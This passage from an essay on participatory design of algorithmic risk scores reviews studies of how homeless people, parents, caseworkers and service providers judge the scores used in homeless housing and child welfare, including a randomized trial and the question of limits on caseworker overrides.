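The study had 21 participants. Four were county workers who used the score, five worked for non-profit service providers, and 12 were or had been homeless. Each met a researcher alone, for nearly two hours on average, and went through eight short comics about the system's design, including one on what the software should predict and another on its data. Participants suggested their own design, heard ideas from earlier participants and then saw what the county had done. The comics suited people who read poorly, and the private sessions meant that nobody had to criticize the county in front of its staff.

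The table lists some of the views people in each group expressed. Kuo and colleagues looked for themes and did not count how many people held each view.

| | County workers | Service providers | People who were or had been homeless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The objective | The most vulnerable should come first, with a separate route for people who need only a little help | The three predictions seem to measure costs to public bodies more than harm to people | Everyone has a right to housing; the score seems to favour people who cause problems for others |
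| The data | Someone who stops using services may be getting worse | Free clinics don't keep the records the score needs, and people new to homelessness may have none | Records are out of date and miss people who avoid hospitals after bad treatment |
| What the system should do | Spare people from repeating their story to every agency | Improve the outdated federal database; judge success by whether people keep their housing | Connect people to all the help they need, not only housing |

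The workers spoke for their clients rather well on the data. One described a person who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops going and stays in a tent. The person's health has probably worsened, but the records show fewer visits. A formerly homeless man explained how this can happen. He had gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times.

Participants disagreed about whether the score should consider race, which it leaves out. One service provider argued that a system can't be fair if it ignores the discrimination Black people face. Several homeless participants wanted race left out, including one who identified as African American and said everybody has their battles. If the provider had been able to type "give Black applicants more weight", the instruction would have gone against the wishes of some of the people it was meant to help.

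County workers also disagreed about who can judge the system. One expected homeless people to have useful things to say about housing programmes but not about the score, while another wanted to bring them back into the discussion. The detailed criticisms homeless people made in this study suggest that they do have useful things to say about the score.

Some homeless participants objected to ranking people at all and wanted the county to provide more housing or prevent homelessness. Typing a priority into the system could not provide that housing, just as San Francisco's school algorithm could not create good schools.

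The county workers and service providers also recruited the homeless participants. This was a sensible way to reach people through someone they trusted, but it probably missed those who avoid services altogether, for whom the score is most likely to be wrong.

### Parents and caseworkers on predicting family risk

Many US child welfare agencies use similar software to help decide which families to investigate. It predicts risk from government records, such as past reports about a family. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people to ask whether such tools should exist. Fourteen said they were parents who had been through the system, 20 had worked in or studied child welfare, and some were both.

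Of the 32 who answered a survey question on whether current tools would improve outcomes, 19 disagreed, five agreed and eight were neutral. They mainly objected to the tools' purpose. They said that agencies punish families who need support, and that predicting risk would help agencies do more of this. After one mother called a domestic violence hotline for help, the agency investigated her and took her child.

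They also thought the records describe the agency as much as the family. The head of a private child welfare agency, herself a former foster child, argued that six past cases mean the agency failed to help six times. A risk formula would typically count those cases against the parents.

Participants proposed very different uses for the data. One was to evaluate the agency, its workers and services, and the people who report families to it. Another was a tool that would advise people legally required to report suspected abuse, such as teachers and doctors, when not to report and where the family could get help instead. Some wanted software to direct childcare, housing or money to families, but others feared that any help connected to the agency would bring more surveillance. Participants also proposed changes that needed no software, such as smaller caseloads or giving families the money spent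 on prediction. Adjusting the weights in a formula for family risk would not achieve any of these proposals.

Parents and workers agreed more than the researchers had expected. In one workshop, all four participants were child welfare workers who wanted to abolish the system. Some parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it instead, so a worker speaking for parents could have called for more change than those parents wanted.

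The participants were probably more critical than average, since they volunteered and 13 of the recruits came through an organization for affected parents. Few had been in foster care and none were under 18. This gap matters because the system exists to protect children, and a parent under investigation can't always speak for the child.

### When workers are free to ignore the score

Some evidence suggests that a risk score can make children safer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial in a Colorado county with 4,681 children who had been reported to child protection. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The tool's developers had chosen to predict foster care entry because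 it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records. Workers could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

Hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. That drop was not quite statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.068), but the result for a combined index of harm was (p = 0.046). Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink, but this could be due to chance. The developers were partners in the study, although the hospital data came from outside the agency.

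The number of investigations did not rise here, although the workshop participants had feared that such tools would increase it. Teams also did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score gave teams a quick summary of the family's history, so they could discuss what had changed. Workers also seem to have considered whether an investigation would do any good, which a risk prediction doesn't show. The researchers estimate that following the scores alone would have produced worse results, but they could not test this directly because doing so would have been illegal and impractical.

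The trial supports giving workers both information and discretion. It doesn't address the parents' objection to the system's purpose, because both groups of families faced the same agency with the same powers.

Discretion can also work against families. According to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), field studies have found that caseworkers notice errors in such tools and override the recommendation or manipulate the information they enter. These responses probably often protect families, but one caseworker in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops, who had learned to override an older risk checklist when a family's strengths outweighed the danger, in practice used overrides "all the time" to make the response tougher. If that worker set the system's objective, the habit would affect every family in the county.

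### Consultation about decisions already taken

Inviting more people into the design process doesn't guarantee them influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which consultation makes a project look legitimate without changing it. They cite cities that require public workshops before approving a building project. The experts can hold the workshop, ignore what people say and still get their permit.

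Public agencies may have little freedom to do better. For *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), Delgado, Yang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Several described laws that required agencies to use a risk tool, so the people those agencies consulted could discuss how to use it but not whether to. Researchers who work independently of agencies can ask whether the tools should exist, as Stapleton and colleagues did, but no agency has to listen to them.

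A text box for priorities could easily become this kind of consultation. In the county that Kuo and colleagues studied, the box might let a worker give more weight to jail bookings than to hospital visits, but the county would already have decided to rank people, chosen the three outcomes and set the supply of housing. Workers there had also lost influence when the software arrived. One service provider recalled that people could discuss, at least once a year, which questions to add to the old questionnaire. Nothing similar replaced those discussions. A plainly worded objective could revive them, since people can argue about a sentence without knowing statistics, but only if the sentence states the whole objective.

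A reasonable argument for letting caseworkers set the objective is that homeless people usually don't get to set it otherwise. Managers and developers do, often based on whatever records are easiest to get. Caseworkers at least meet the people who are scored wrongly. One had to file a special request while trying to find housing for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years but scored only three.

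This makes a strong case for letting workers correct an objective, but their authority to set one is more doubtful. A worker who knows that a client needs housing can't tell from that whether he should come before someone on a colleague's list whom the worker has never met. Workers also have interests of their own, such as a manageable caseload, which their clients may not share.

### Veto, appeal, publication and limits

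The strongest protection would be to let affected people refuse a system. Stapleton and colleagues mention that parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, blocked an algorithm for identifying children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. They had no formal veto, so they had to organize a campaign. A formal veto would need rules about who holds it, since parents and children can have different interests. Using it would also leave the previous system in place. In the county Kuo and colleagues studied, the previous system was a questionnaire that asked applicants whether they had exchanged sex for money, and the county had replaced it partly to avoid retraumatizing people.

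An appeal helps one person at a time, and only if that person knows about the decision. In Colorado, families often never learn that someone reported them. In the housing system, a worker who doubts a score can use a different assessment based on the applicant's own answers, but county workers said their managers discouraged this. Applicants depend on a worker to start that assessment. One woman phoned the county to update her information after her health changed, but couldn't reach anyone. Letting applicants request the other assessment themselves would be a simple improvement, though every successful appeal moves someone else down the list.

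Publishing the objective has few drawbacks, but how it is presented matters. The county had published long technical reports on its score, yet one worker who used it every day said the developers had told the supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". After seeing the comics, the same worker felt able to explain scores to applicants, and a homeless participant decided to send in new medical documents. Publication can also help people game a system. One participant said that being good at taking tests had helped them get housing through the questionnaire. But secrecy doesn't prevent this, and it favours people with a well-informed caseworker.

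Agencies can also limit how much one worker may change. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who can override the standard rule only a fixed number of times. With two decisions left and one override, the worker should use it now only if the gain is at least

$$(1-p)\times\text{average gain when an override would help}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the standard rule will already pick the right household next time. If $p$ is one half and the average gain is 10 points, the threshold is 5. A household that would gain 4 points more than its rival therefore misses out today, and the override may go unused tomorrow.

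Such limits can also make people's chances depend on when they apply. In the St. Louis data, caseworkers departed from the usual pattern most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could also explain this, and the researchers had to infer the usual pattern from past decisions.

Counting changes makes less sense for typed goals, because a single sentence can move hundreds of people. A better rule would limit how many people an instruction can move before someone else reviews it. For example, an agency could hold any instruction that moves more than 20 people on the waiting list until a supervisor and a few former clients have looked at who moves up or down. The instruction about hospital visits would move 200 people up, and the reviewers might notice that many of them had recovered or left the county.
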